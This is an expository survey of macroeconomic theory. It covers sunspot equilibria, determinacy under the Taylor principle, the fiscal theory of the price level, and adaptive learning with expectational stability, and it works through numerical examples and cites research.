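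The quantity 2π − 1 is the correlation between the signal in one period and the next. In *Expectational Stability of Resonant Frequency Sunspot Equilibria*, Evans and Honkapohja (2001) named the condition after resonance because only signals with exactly the right correlation can sustain these two-state fluctuations, much as pushes keep a swing going only if they match its period. If b = −2 but π is 0.3, people who expect fluctuations of size a produce fluctuations of size 0.8a, so their forecasts are wrong.

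Some economists have doubted the idea because it seems to depend on the coincidence of a signal with a correlation of exactly −½. The autoregressive equilibria avoid this coincidence, since any unforecastable δ will do and x develops the required correlation by itself, but people then have to base their forecasts on past values of x as well as on the signal. Evans and McGough (2015) argue instead that the exact condition is an artefact of treating the economy as linear. They find that if people use the best linear forecasting rule in a nonlinear economy, a range of correlations near 1/b can support sunspots.

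A curved version of the two-state example also allows a range of values for π. Suppose the reaction to expectations weakens when the movements are large, so that x(t) is the expected value of −2x(t+1) + x(t+1)³. The condition becomes 1 = (2π − 1)(a² − 2). A signal with π = 0.2 now works, with x switching between about 0.58 and −0.58, and the swings shrink to zero as π approaches 1/4. Curvature relaxes the condition on the signal and determines the size of the swings, which the linear equation left open. It does not explain why people would follow a particular signal, or any signal at all, which is a question for theories of learning.

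### News, bubbles and correlated equilibrium

News about fundamentals also moves outcomes before the fundamentals change, but it concerns something that will directly affect outcomes. In the equation with shocks and b = ½, reliable news that u will be 1 next period raises x by exactly ½ today. A sunspot carries no such information, and the size of the response to it is arbitrary. The distinction is less sharp in practice, because a signal may have a small real effect and a large coordinating effect. Shell cites work by Rodolfo Manuelli and Peck in which sunspot equilibria are the limit of ordinary equilibria as uncertainty about fundamentals vanishes.

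A bubble is a price above the value of an asset's future income, which people pay because they expect to sell at an even higher price. It can obey the same formula as a sunspot. For a share with b = β = 0.95, x(t) = x(t−1)/b + δ(t) describes a bubble that must grow by about 5% per period on average. A bubble can occur without randomness, while fluctuations around an indeterminate steady state need not grow. The two can occur together, for example when a random signal determines when a bubble bursts.

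Game theorists already had a related concept, Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium of 1974. Suppose two drivers meet at a narrow bridge. If both give way, each gets 6. If only one goes, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both go, they get nothing. Tossing a public coin to decide who goes gives each an average of 4.5. Suppose instead that a device picks at random, with equal probability, among three outcomes in which both give way, only the first driver goes, or only the second goes, and it tells each driver only their own part. A driver told to go knows the other will give way, and so gets 7 by going rather than 6 by giving way. A driver told to give way knows the other is equally likely to go or give way, so giving way is worth 4 on average and going 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey, and each gets 5 on average.

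The gain arises because the drivers see different parts of the signal. In *Correlated equilibria and sunspots* (1987), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole found that extrinsic randomness can affect a simple finite-horizon economy only if people observe the randomness differently. Sunspot equilibria differ from correlated equilibria in that people may also trade securities that transfer income between states. Shell reports that in a class of market games, every correlated equilibrium can arise as a sunspot equilibrium, but some sunspot equilibria are not correlated equilibria.

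### Business cycles driven by beliefs

Cass and Shell first regarded sunspots as essential coordination devices, but according to Saïdi (2024) the status of sunspots changed as economists moved from overlapping-generations models to models with infinitely lived agents. The standard business-cycle model of the 1980s had a single infinitely lived household, and random changes in technology drove its booms and recessions. The market outcome in this model is the one a benevolent planner would choose, so sunspots cannot matter when preferences and technology are convex.

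Jess Benhabib and Roger Farmer changed this in 1994 by adding a production externality that gives the economy as a whole increasing returns to scale. Suppose households become optimistic about the return on capital, and invest and work more. In the standard model, the additional capital lowers the return, so their optimism proves wrong. If increasing returns are strong enough, the additional activity raises the return and their optimism proves correct. *Indeterminacy and sunspots in macroeconomics* (Benhabib and Farmer, 1999) surveys related models with monopolistic competition or several production sectors. Other economists have found that monetary policy can also create indeterminacy.

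Farmer and Jang-Ting Guo calibrated the 1994 model to match the main facts about business cycles, with sunspots as the only source of randomness. The model needed an uncomfortably large externality. In 1998 Yi Wen reduced it to a more reasonable size by letting firms vary how intensively they use their capital, and still matched the facts. These results show that sunspots could produce fluctuations like the observed ones, but they are weaker evidence that sunspots actually did, because models driven by changes in technology already matched many of the same facts.

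The main empirical objection is that a sunspot is hard to distinguish from an unmeasured fundamental. Suppose the data follow x(t) = ½x(t−1) + δ(t). They could come from an economy with b = 2, no shocks to fundamentals, and sunspots δ, or from one with b = ½ and an unobserved fundamental that follows u(t) = ½u(t−1) + ¾δ(t). In the second economy, the only non-explosive equilibrium is x(t) = (4/3)u(t), which produces exactly the same series, so no amount of data on x alone can distinguish the two economies.

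Woodford replied that conventional models have the same problem, because they also attribute much of what happens to shocks that nobody observes independently. He suggested comparing countries and periods with different institutions, since sunspot theories predict instability under some financial rules and not others. Such comparisons do test the theories, but a change in the rules also changes how an economy responds to ordinary shocks.

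Measuring b directly, for example from how people act on the expectations they report in surveys, would also help. In a later version of their paper, Evans and McGough (2019) stress that learnable sunspot equilibria must satisfy definite restrictions on how outcomes are correlated over time, so the theory does not fit just any data. But even a firm finding that |b| exceeds 1 would show only that sunspot equilibria are possible in the economy. The surprises δ might still be people's reactions to real news, though the fundamentals would not determine how large those reactions are.

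## Determinacy and the Taylor principle in monetary models

A central bank can partly choose b, because the way it changes interest rates when inflation moves determines how strongly expected inflation affects inflation today. In the simplest monetary economy, prices are flexible and the real interest rate, which is the nominal rate minus expected inflation, is constant. Let π and i be the deviations of inflation and the nominal interest rate from their normal levels, so that i(t) = E[π(t+1)]. If the central bank sets i(t) = φπ·π(t), then

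π(t) = (1/φπ)·E[π(t+1)].

*Informational Inertia and the Taylor Principle* (Meyer-Gohde and Tzaawa-Krenzler, 2025) uses an example from John Cochrane, the equation x(t) = b·E[x(t+1)] with b = 1/φπ. If φπ is 1.5, b is about 0.67, and the only non-explosive solution is for inflation to stay at its normal level. If φπ is 0.8, b is 1.25, and sunspots can move inflation indefinitely.

The Taylor principle is the requirement that φπ exceed 1. John Taylor's 1993 formula, which *The Taylor Rule* restates, raises the interest rate by 1.5 points for each additional percentage point of inflation and by half a point for each percentage point of output above trend.

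### Counting unstable roots

In this economy E[π(t+1)] = φπ·π(t), so any deviation of inflation is expected to be multiplied by φπ each period. This factor is the model's root, and it is unstable if its absolute value exceeds 1. A linear model with several variables has several roots, each governing one combination of the variables.

Past decisions fix some variables, such as the capital stock, while others, such as inflation, can jump when news arrives. An unstable root makes its combination of variables explode unless the jump variables take the right values, so each unstable root determines one of them. Olivier Blanchard and Charles Kahn turned this into a general test in 1980. Apart from exceptional cases, a linear model has one non-explosive solution if it has as many unstable roots as jump variables, many if it has fewer unstable roots, and none if it has more.

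### The Taylor principle with sticky prices

Most central banks use models in which firms change their prices only occasionally. The basic version, the New Keynesian model, has three equations:

y(t) = E[y(t+1)] − σ(i(t) − E[π(t+1)])

π(t) = β·E[π(t+1)] + κ·y(t)

i(t) = φπ·π(t) + φy·y(t)

Here y is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds the level it would have if prices were flexible. In the first equation, households spend less today when the real interest rate is high, and σ measures how much less. The second is the Phillips curve, in which firms raise prices faster when output is high or when they expect more inflation. The third is the central bank's rule.

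Inflation and output can both jump, so a unique solution needs two unstable roots. If φπ and φy are not negative, there are two exactly when

κ(φπ − 1) + (1 − β)φy > 0.

Suppose β = 0.99, κ = 0.1 and φπ = 0.9, so the central bank responds to inflation less than one for one. In the condition for a unique equilibrium, κ(φπ − 1) + (1 − β)φy > 0, the first term is then −0.01 and the second is 0.01φy. The sum is −0.005 when φy = 0.5, so there are many equilibria, and +0.005 when φy = 1.5, so there is only one.

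A response to output can make up for a weak response to inflation because inflation and output move together in this model, even in the long run. If inflation is permanently one point higher, the Phillips curve implies that output is (1 − β)/κ = 0.1 points higher. The interest rate therefore rises by a total of 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95 points in the first case and 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05 points in the second. The general form of the Taylor principle requires this total to exceed 1.

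Many economists doubt that permanently higher inflation keeps output higher. Meyer-Gohde and Tzaawa-Krenzler studied models in which it does not, and in which prices adjust slowly because firms have old or imprecise information. In those models, no response to output can replace the response to inflation, so φπ itself must exceed 1 for the equilibrium to be unique, and both of the policies above would leave many equilibria.

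The smaller roots under the two policies are also close, although one policy gives a unique equilibrium and the other gives many. With σ = 1, the roots are 1.62 and 0.992 when φy is 0.5, and 2.61 and 1.003 when it is 1.5. If a period is a quarter of a year, a sunspot movement governed by the root of 0.992 takes 21 years to fade by half. When φy is 1.5, the corresponding path, which the test rules out as explosive, takes 55 years to double. Uniqueness can therefore depend on what people expect about the very distant future.

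### US monetary policy before and after 1979

American inflation was high and unstable in the 1970s. Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 1979, and by the mid-1980s inflation was much lower. In *Monetary Policy Rules and Macroeconomic Stability* (1998; journal version 2000), Clarida, Gali and Gertler estimated how the Fed's interest rate responded to expected inflation and output before and after 1979. They found a much stronger response to inflation after 1979 and concluded that the earlier policy had allowed self-fulfilling fluctuations. When they measured output against a quadratic trend, they estimated the pre-1979 response to inflation at 0.80 in one version of the paper and 0.75 in the other. With a response of 0.80, a one-point rise in expected inflation lowers the real interest rate by 0.2 points, which encourages spending and helps the expectation come true. They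 assumed β = 0.99 and κ = 0.3, so the response to output would have had to exceed 6 to compensate for the weak response to inflation.

A weak response to inflation makes sunspots possible, but it does not establish that they occurred. In *Testing for Indeterminacy* (2003, final version 2004), Lubik and Schorfheide estimated the whole three-equation model, allowing for either one equilibrium or many. The two cases can be distinguished in the data because a model with many equilibria has fewer unstable roots and tends to show richer patterns of persistence. Their prior probability of a unique equilibrium was 53%. The data from 1960 to mid-1979 reduced this almost to zero, and the data from late 1982 to 1997 raised it to about 98%. Their estimates of the response to inflation were 0.8 to 0.9 in the first period and 2.2 in the second. When they included the disinflation of 1979 to 1982 in the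 later period, the probability of a unique equilibrium in that period fell to between 38% and 70%, depending on their prior assumptions.

The estimates give little evidence that sunspots themselves drove the inflation of the 1970s. The data slightly favoured a version with multiple equilibria but no sunspot shocks, in which indeterminacy only changed how the economy responded to ordinary shocks. The free coefficient k had the same effect in the linear model with b = 2.

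Lubik and Schorfheide warn that their method can mistake an omitted source of persistence for indeterminacy, an instance of the familiar problem of distinguishing sunspots from unmeasured fundamentals. They therefore compared their model with a richer one that had more persistence and only one equilibrium. The pre-1979 data still favoured the simpler model with multiple equilibria.

The choice of data matters more. Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation*, replaced revised statistics with Fed staff's forecasts from the time. This raised the estimated response to inflation before 1979 to 1.64, only slightly below the later figure. The main change in 1979 was that the response to the output gap fell by more than half. Before then, policymakers had failed to notice that productivity growth had slowed, and on average they believed that output was 4.9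 points further below potential than it was. Orphanides calculates that, under the policy rule of the time, this error pushed inflation about 4.4 points above the Fed's target. If the error was independent of inflation, it was a large policy shock in an economy with one equilibrium.

Mavroeidis (2007), in *Testing for indeterminacy in U.S. monetary policy*, checked the original finding with statistical methods that remain valid when the data contain little information about the policy rule. The tests still showed a weak response before 1979, but the evidence for the later period was inconclusive. Mavroeidis points out that successful policy could explain this. When a central bank removes self-fulfilling fluctuations, inflation becomes harder to predict, and economists have less variation from which to estimate how the bank responds to predicted inflation. The tests do not address Orphanides's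 criticism, because they use the same revised data as Clarida and colleagues.

Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko (2011) pointed out that the usual condition assumes average inflation near zero, and that a higher average requires a stronger response. The Fed could therefore have satisfied the Taylor principle in the 1970s and still have left room for self-fulfilling inflation. Castelnuovo and Fanelli (2011) observe that studies using different models have reached different conclusions about the period before Volcker. There is good evidence that policy changed around 1979, but the claim that this change took the economy from many equilibria to one depends on the data and the model.

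### Paths that the root count leaves out

The root count applies only near one steady state, and only if we assume that inflation will not explode. An interest-rate rule that respects the lower bound shows why both restrictions matter.

Suppose the real interest rate and the inflation target are both 2%, and a period is a year. The central bank raises or lowers its nominal rate by 1.5 points for each point that inflation is above or below target, but cannot go below zero. The nominal rate i is therefore the larger of 1 + 1.5π and zero, where π is inflation in percent. With flexible prices, expected inflation next year is i − 2.

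If the real interest rate is 2%, inflation can stay at its 2% target with a nominal rate of 4%, but it can also stay at −2% with a nominal rate of zero. Jess Benhabib, Stephanie Schmitt-Grohé and Martín Uribe found this second steady state in 2001. It exists because a rule that responds strongly to inflation near the target must stop responding when the nominal rate reaches its floor.

If inflation starts at 1.9% instead of the 2% target, the gap grows by half each year until the interest rate reaches zero, and after ten years inflation is at −2%, where it remains. This path never explodes, so the usual restriction does not exclude it. Any other starting point slightly below the target also leads to −2%. The equilibrium at the target is therefore unique only among paths that stay close to it.

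If inflation starts at 2.1%, its gap from 2% grows by half each year without limit, and inflation passes 60% after 16 years. The usual restriction rules this path out, but Cochrane objected in 2011 that nothing in the model justifies applying it. Economists exclude many explosive paths because a household would not let its real wealth grow forever without spending some of it. In a flexible-price economy, though, output and consumption can stay normal while inflation explodes, so no household has a reason to behave differently. Inflation explodes because the central bank responds strongly to it. Angeletos and Lian (2022), in *Determinacy without the Taylor Principle*, summarize Cochrane as arguing that the Taylor principle amounts to a threat to blow up inflation and interest rates.

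One defence of the Taylor principle is that people could learn the non-explosive equilibrium but not the others, though Cochrane and Bennett McCallum disagreed about this. Another is that the central bank can promise to control the money supply instead, or to back the currency with a commodity, if inflation leaves certain bounds. This escape clause excludes the explosive paths, so the Taylor principle only has to exclude the other unwanted ones. Economists have also designed policies that leave a workable equilibrium after every deviation.

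Sticky prices weaken Cochrane's objection somewhat. In the model of *Fear, Indeterminacy, and Policy Responses* (Khorrami and Mendo, 2024), very fast explosions are impossible because they would push output to extremes that households would reject, or impose unlimited costs on firms that change prices. Slower explosions may still be consistent with everyone's plans.

Khorrami and Mendo also found equilibria that exist only in the nonlinear model. If households fear that output will be volatile, they spend less as a precaution, which causes a recession. This caution also implies that spending is expected to recover, so the recession does not keep deepening and the fear can sustain itself. No conventional Taylor rule, however aggressive, eliminates all these equilibria. A rule that responds directly to the premium people demand for bearing risk can eliminate them, but only if interest rates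 can fall without limit.

### The equations and the selection rule

Economists usually leave the choice among solutions to software. Such programs combine the model's equations, including how expectations enter them, with a rule for selecting one solution. Okano (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection and Closure in DSGE Solution Methods*, separates the two. The standard selection rule keeps only paths that do not explode. When a program reports indeterminacy, the equations have solutions and may be sound, but this rule has not narrowed those solutions to one.

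Different programs give the same answer to within one part in a hundred million because they apply the same selection rule to the same equations. Their agreement confirms the arithmetic but is no evidence that people would coordinate on the equilibrium the rule selects.

If the standard selection rule does not select a single equilibrium, an economist can keep the model and add another criterion, such as choosing the path with the least variance, which removes sunspots. The economist can also change the model so that the standard rule works. Assuming that the central bank responds more aggressively to inflation changes a coefficient, while the fiscal theory of the price level adds an equation.

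### The fiscal theory of the price level

The added equation concerns government debt:

nominal debt / price level = present value of future real surpluses.

A surplus here is tax revenue minus spending other than interest. Suppose the government owes 100 and people expect surpluses worth 100, so the price level is 1. The government then cuts taxes, and people expect surpluses worth only 80, with no later tax rise to make up the difference. Bondholders now own more debt than future surpluses will repay, and they spend the excess. With flexible prices, the price level rises to 1.25, which reduces the real value of the debt to 80. In the conventional view, the government would instead raise later surpluses to match the debt, so the equation would not restrict prices.

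Eric Leeper classified the possible combinations in 1991. The root count reproduces the classification in the flexible-price economy, which now has two roots. One is φπ, as before. The other governs real debt, and equals 1/β minus the amount by which the government raises its surplus for each unit of extra debt. Inflation is the only variable that can jump freely, so a unique solution needs exactly one unstable root. With β = 0.99:

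| Response to inflation, φπ | Response of surplus to debt | Roots | Non-explosive solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 1.5 and 0.96 | One |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 and 1.01 | One |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 and 0.96 | Many |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 and 1.01 | None |

The first row is the conventional case, in which the central bank controls inflation and the government adjusts its surpluses. The second is the fiscal theory, in which inflation must jump exactly enough to stop debt from exploding.

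Critics such as Narayana Kocherlakota and Christopher Phelan regard a refusal to adjust surpluses as a threat to blow up the government's budget. Cochrane rejects this reading and adds that the Taylor principle also relies on a threat. The fiscal theory does have an advantage, because households' own plans rule out real debt that grows forever at the rate of interest but do not rule out exploding inflation. The theory also eliminates the volatile equilibria that Khorrami and Mendo found.

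Angeletos and Lian consider the two approaches equally coherent. The approaches are hard to test against each other because they rest on what governments and central banks would do in situations that never arise in equilibrium. However, the equilibria differ in how deficits, inflation and interest rates should move together.

### A small loss of social memory

Angeletos and Lian propose a third approach, which changes the assumption about what people know. They assume that each generation learns about current shocks but only imperfectly inherits knowledge of past ones, so that a share (1 − λ)^k of people know about a shock from k periods ago. If λ is zero, everyone knows all past shocks, and the usual multiplicity appears. If λ is above zero, however small, the fundamental solution is the only non-explosive one, even if the central bank does not respond to inflation at all. The fundamental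 solution is the one that depends on the smallest set of relevant variables, such as x(t) = u(t) in the equation with independent shocks.

To see why, let a(k) be the effect of a sunspot on the outcome k periods later. People respond to an old sunspot only if they know about it and expect a response next period, so

a(k) = b·(1 − λ)^k·a(k+1).

With b = 2 and perfect memory, each effect is half the one before and the sunspot fades away. Suppose instead that λ is 0.01. The effects still shrink at first, but fewer people remember the sunspot each period, and those who do must expect a larger response to justify their own. After 69 periods, fewer than half remember it and the effects must grow. After 139 periods, they exceed the original effect and continue to grow without limit. A solution is therefore non-explosive only if the sunspot has no effect from the start.

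The reasoning resembles that of global games. People far in the future will not respond because most will not know about the sunspot. People slightly earlier can foresee this, so they will not respond either, and so on back to the present. This argument requires remarkable foresight, though, because in the example the effect has shrunk to about three hundred-billionths of its original size before the difficulty begins.

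Ruling out sunspots also requires memory to vanish completely. If a fixed share of people always remembered, sunspots could survive whenever b exceeded 1 divided by that share. With b = 2, slightly more than half would be enough. A signal that meets the resonant frequency condition also survives, because people then need to know only its current value, but Angeletos and Lian consider this coincidence unlikely.

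A more serious possibility is that past outcomes take the place of memory. If everyone knows last period's output exactly, they can coordinate on it without remembering the sunspot that moved it. Angeletos and Lian show that a little private error in observing past output restores uniqueness. A small, quickly forgotten shock to fundamentals also restores it, even if people observe past outcomes perfectly. But private error doesn't rule out multiplicity if a published statistic is common knowledge. Angeletos and Lian also acknowledge that noisy information about public debt could bring back the fiscal theory's equilibrium, which their main result excludes.

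Like the Taylor principle, the result is local. It assumes that people expect the economy to stay near a given steady state, so it cannot determine whether inflation will be 2% or −2% in the earlier example, and an escape clause is still needed to rule out explosive paths. The argument also fails when prices are perfectly flexible, because output then no longer depends on what consumers expect one another to spend.

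Even with a unique equilibrium, output can fluctuate because people overreact to noisy public news or misjudge what others believe. Angeletos and Lian argue that a strong response to inflation would still help dampen these fluctuations. They present their work as a justification for choosing the fundamental solution, and accept that multiplicity could return if markets or other institutions gave people enough common knowledge. They suspect, but have not proved, that this is harder here than in a bank run, because a sunspot equilibrium needs an endless chain of future generations to keep responding.

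## Adaptive learning and expectational stability

The selection rules in monetary models pick out an equilibrium without describing how anyone reaches it. Learning theorists instead assume that people do not know the equilibrium and forecast from past data. Evans (2021), in *Theories of Learning and Economic Policy*, defends this assumption with a "cognitive consistency principle" that people in a model should be about as smart as professional economists. Economists do not know the true model of the economy either, so they estimate forecasting equations and update them as data arrive. An equilibrium is a plausible prediction if people who forecast this way return to it after a small error, but probably not if they move away from it, even though forecasts at that equilibrium would be correct.

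### Repeating the last price and averaging past prices

Take a crop market like Muth's, where a higher expected price lowers the actual one. Suppose that, apart from random shocks,

price = 9 − 2 × expected price.

The only self-confirming forecast is 3. Farmers who expect the last price to repeat itself never reach it. After a price of 4, they plant so much that the next price is 1. They then plant little, and the price rises to 7. The formula puts the next price at −5. A real crop would not sell at a negative price, but the swings would double each season until something outside the formula limited them.

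Now suppose farmers expect the average of all past prices. The first price is again 4, so the second is 1. The average is then 2.5, which makes the third price 4. The average of 4, 1 and 4 is 3, and the price stays there. The average reaches 3 exactly because of the numbers in this example, but convergence doesn't depend on that coincidence. The t-th price has a weight of 1/t in the average, so including it multiplies the gap between the average and 3 by 1 − 3/t. After the third season this factor is between 0 and 1, so the average no longer overshoots.

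Let b be the slope of the actual price with respect to the forecast, here −2. Using last season's price as the forecast multiplies the gap between forecast and equilibrium by b each season, so forecasts converge only if b lies between −1 and 1. Using the average of past prices multiplies the gap by 1 − (1 − b)/t in season t, so forecasts converge whenever b is below 1, however negative it is. If b exceeds 1, forecasts converge under neither method, because every error produces a larger error in the same direction.

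### Perceived and actual laws of motion

In the general method, people forecast each period with a perceived law of motion, an equation whose coefficients they estimate from data. They act on the forecast, and their actions produce an outcome. They then add this outcome to their data and re-estimate the coefficients for the next period.

In the crop market, the perceived law of motion is that the price equals a constant θ plus noise. Farmers therefore forecast θ, and under the actual law of motion the price equals 9 − 2θ plus noise. The T-map takes the coefficients of the perceived law to those of the actual law, so here T(θ) = 9 − 2θ. A rational expectations equilibrium is a fixed point of T, where the perceived law correctly describes the economy that results when people use it to forecast.

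Most models have more than one coefficient. Take x(t) = b·E[x(t+1)] + u(t) again, but let the shock persist, so that a share ρ of it carries over to the next period on average. People suspect that today's shock helps to predict tomorrow's outcome, and their perceived law is

x(t+1) = a + c·u(t) + noise.

They forecast a + c·u(t), which makes today's outcome ba + (bc + 1)u(t). The same relation will hold tomorrow, when the shock will average ρu(t). The correct forecasting coefficients are therefore

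T(a, c) = (ba, ρ(bc + 1)).

When b and ρ are both ½, people's belief that the shock has no predictive value (c = 0) makes the correct coefficient ½. If they adopt ½, the correct coefficient becomes 5/8. The believed and correct coefficients match at c = 2/3 and a = 0, which is the fundamental solution.

An equilibrium is expectationally stable, or E-stable, if beliefs θ near it return to it under the equation

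dθ/dτ = T(θ) − θ.

τ is a notional time, and the equation moves beliefs gradually toward the values they currently produce. In the crop market the right-hand side is 9 − 3θ, which is positive when θ is below 3 and negative when it is above 3, so beliefs converge to 3 from either side. With one coefficient, an equilibrium is E-stable if the slope of T there is below 1. With several, the eigenvalues of the matrix of slopes must all have real parts below 1. In the shock example, the two eigenvalues are b and ρb, so b < 1 is enough.

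This condition differs from the one for determinacy, which requires b to be between −1 and 1 in the same model. With b = −2, as in Evans and McGough's money economy, many non-explosive equilibria exist, yet people can learn the fundamental solution.

### Why a smooth equation describes noisy learning

Real learners revise their estimates once a period, from data full of shocks. For a simple average, the revision is

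new estimate = old estimate + (1/t) × (latest price − old estimate).

The factor 1/t is the gain. Between periods 10,000 and 10,100 it is about 0.0001, so the estimate hardly moves and we can treat it as fixed at θ. Prices over those hundred periods scatter around T(θ). The shocks largely cancel, so the average forecast error is about T(θ) − θ. The hundred gains add up to about 0.01, so the estimate moves by about 0.01 × (T(θ) − θ). If we measure time by adding up gains instead of counting periods, beliefs move at the rate T(θ) − θ, as in the equation for E-stability. Mathematicians call this approach stochastic approximation.

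Moll (2024), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, sets out two conditions on the gains. Their sum must be infinite, so that learning can correct any initial error, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that shocks eventually stop moving the estimate. The sequence 1, ½, ⅓, … satisfies both. As the gains shrink, each unit of notional time τ covers more calendar periods. With this sequence, one unit lasts from period 100 to period 272, and the next lasts until period 739.

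Least squares with several coefficients works the same way, except that people also estimate how their predictors vary and use this to divide each forecast error among the coefficients. Bray and Savin (1986), in *Rational Expectations Equilibria, Learning, and Model Specification*, studied such learners in a market with a production lag. They noted that the learners estimate a misspecified model, because the regression treats the relation between the price and its predictors as constant when it shifts as forecasts change. The estimates can still converge. Evans (2019), in *Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics*, states the theorem that estimates in this market converge to the equilibrium with probability 1 if b is below 1 and with probability 0 if b is above 1.

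*Convergence of Least Squares Learning Mechanisms in Self-Referential Linear Stochastic Models* (Marcet and Sargent, 1989) extended the result to a broad class of linear models, using a theorem Lennart Ljung had proved for control engineering. It showed that learning can converge only to a rational expectations equilibrium that is stable under the differential equation. Its guarantee of convergence also requires beliefs to keep returning to the equilibrium's basin of attraction. One way to ensure this is a "projection facility", under which people disregard any observation that would push their estimates outside a chosen region. Marcet and Sargent interpret this as people ignoring data that conflict with their prior views. Even then, beliefs can get stuck at the edge of the region if the differential equation points outward there.

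Evans and Honkapohja's 2001 book on learning extended these results to many more models. Economists now usually check E-stability and infer that least-squares learners would converge, a shortcut known as the E-stability principle.

### Depositors who learn

In the bank example the belief is the expected share of withdrawals, p, and the T-map is the response function R(p) = 3p² − 2p³. The differential equation becomes

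dp/dτ = R(p) − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The right-hand side is negative when p is between 0 and 1/2 and positive when p is between 1/2 and 1. Beliefs that start below 1/2 therefore fall to 0, and those that start above 1/2 rise to 1. These two ranges are the basins of attraction of the good and the bad equilibrium. The equilibrium at 1/2 is the boundary between them, and even a slight error moves learners away from it.

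Because R never slopes downward, forecasting that the last outcome will repeat leads to the same two limits here as averaging past outcomes, but much faster. From a forecast of 40%, this rule produces withdrawals of 35%, 28%, 20%, 10% and 3%. Someone who averages, counting the initial 40% as one observation, would still expect 27% after ten observations.

Learning thus eliminates one of the three equilibria, and which of the other two depositors reach depends on history. Learning also requires many repetitions, so depositors would have to watch a long series of similar banks. Early observations carry so much weight that, if withdrawals are subject to random shocks, a few bad ones could move beliefs from 45% across the boundary and lead to a run.

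### Interest-rate rules that people can learn

A central bank's rule determines how strongly expected inflation feeds back into actual inflation, and hence whether people can learn the equilibrium it wants. Evans illustrates this with a simplified sticky-price economy in which the interest rate responds to expected inflation with strength φπ. In the notation of the New Keynesian model, the slope of the T-map is

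b = 1 − κσ(φπ − 1).

With κ = 0.1 and σ = 1, a response of φπ = 1.5 gives a slope of 0.95. If people expect inflation to be one point above target, it turns out to be 0.95 points above, and they revise their forecast down. If the central bank holds the interest rate fixed, φπ is 0 and the slope is 1.1. The same forecast then leads to inflation 1.1 points above target, and people revise their forecast further up.

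Under rational expectations, by contrast, every non-explosive path leads back to the steady state when the interest rate is fixed, and "neo-Fisherian" economists inferred that a central bank could raise inflation by pegging interest rates higher. Evans reports a simulation with McGough in which the bank raises its inflation target from 1% to 3% and fixes its interest rate at 4% instead of 2%. People immediately expect 2.8% inflation. Actual inflation is slightly lower, so expectations fall, the real interest rate rises and output contracts. Because the nominal rate cannot respond, the recession keeps getting worse.

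Bullard and Mitra (2002), in *Learning about monetary policy rules*, compared several rules in the three-equation New Keynesian model. When the interest rate responds to current inflation and output, satisfying the general form of the Taylor principle makes the equilibrium both unique and learnable. If the central bank instead responds to last period's figures, some settings produce a unique equilibrium that people cannot learn. If it responds to forecasts, a response to inflation above one for one combined with a strong response to output produces many equilibria, though the fundamental solution remains learnable. The rule that reliably produces a unique and learnable equilibrium responds more than one for one to inflation and only slightly to anything else.

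Suppose a central bank assumes rational expectations, calculates the best interest rate for every possible shock, and commits to setting it. Evans explains that people cannot learn the resulting equilibrium, because the bank does not adjust the rate when their expectations are wrong. They can learn it if the bank responds to their actual expectations as well as to the shocks.

### The deflation trap

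Learners also would not follow the rational expectations path to the second steady state, which exists because interest rates cannot fall below zero. In the flexible-price example with a target of 2%, that path led from 1.9% inflation down to −2%. The nominal rate has to equal 2% plus expected inflation, and the central bank sets it at 1 + 1.5π, so inflation is about 1.93% when people expect 1.9%. Even when they expect −1.9%, inflation is −0.6%, and their forecasts rise back toward the target. If people expect inflation below −2%, the example has no equilibrium, because the interest rate would have to be negative.

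Evans, Guse and Honkapohja (2008) examined what happens in that region when prices are sticky. According to *Learning and Macroeconomics* (Evans and Honkapohja, 2009), the target is stable under learning but the low-inflation steady state is not. Suppose people near the low steady state become slightly more pessimistic. The interest rate has almost no room to fall, so lower expected inflation raises the real rate and people spend less. Output and inflation drop, people lower their forecasts again, and the economy enters a deflationary spiral. A financial crisis that lowers expectations enough could therefore move the economy out of the target's basin of attraction.

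The proposed remedy is an inflation floor set between the two steady states. If normal policy would let inflation fall below the floor, the central bank cuts interest rates to nearly zero, and if this is not enough, the government buys more goods. In the model, this policy makes the target stable from any starting beliefs, but a floor for output does not always work.

These conclusions depend on how people learn. *Slow Learning* (Christiano, Eichenbaum and Johannsen, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Arifovic and colleagues in which a different learning process makes the low-inflation steady state stable.

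### Other algorithms and longer horizons

The E-stability principle has no general proof, and it can fail even when agents use a learning method only slightly different from least squares. Heinemann (2000), in *Convergence of Adaptive Learning and Expectational Stability*, studied stochastic gradient learning, a simpler method common in training neural networks. It adjusts each coefficient in proportion to the forecast error and the coefficient's predictor, without correcting for how much the predictors vary. With one coefficient, this affects only the speed of learning, but with several it can also change the values they settle on.

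For example, let v and w be the distances of two coefficients from their equilibrium values, and suppose that under the E-stability dynamics they change at the rates v − 4w and v − 2w. Both distances shrink to zero because the damping of w outweighs the growth of v. If the first predictor varies so much that gradient learning adjusts v three times as fast, the rate for v becomes 3v − 12w. The growth of v then outweighs the damping of w, and beliefs spiral away from the same equilibrium.

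In Heinemann's model, outcomes depend on forecasts of both the current and the next period. When people forecast only from the last outcome, stability under gradient learning coincides with E-stability. When they also use the last shock, Heinemann proved that gradient learning cannot reach some E-stable equilibria, and found in simulations that it sometimes settles at equilibria that are not E-stable. Chryssi Giannitsarou's *E-Stability Does Not Imply Learnability* (2005) gives another counterexample. The theorems for least squares still hold, but these results show that learnability depends on the learning rule as well as the equilibrium.

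Another objection is that most of the monetary results assume households forecast only one period ahead. Preston (2005), in *Learning about Monetary Policy Rules when Long-Horizon Expectations Matter*, argues that a household planning its spending needs forecasts of income, inflation and interest rates far into the future. The one-period equations describe the economy correctly under rational expectations, but a learner could not rely on them without knowing how everyone else decides. Preston rebuilt the model with long-horizon forecasts and still found that the Taylor principle determines whether people can learn the equilibrium, and that they cannot learn it under rules that respond only to outside shocks.

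### How long learning takes

With a gain of 1/t, the gap between beliefs and equilibrium shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t^(1−b). Closing two thirds of the gap takes about 3^(1/(1−b)) periods, which is 9 periods if b is 0.5 and 59,049 if b is 0.9. Learning is slow when expectations are nearly self-fulfilling because wrong forecasts produce outcomes that seem to confirm them.

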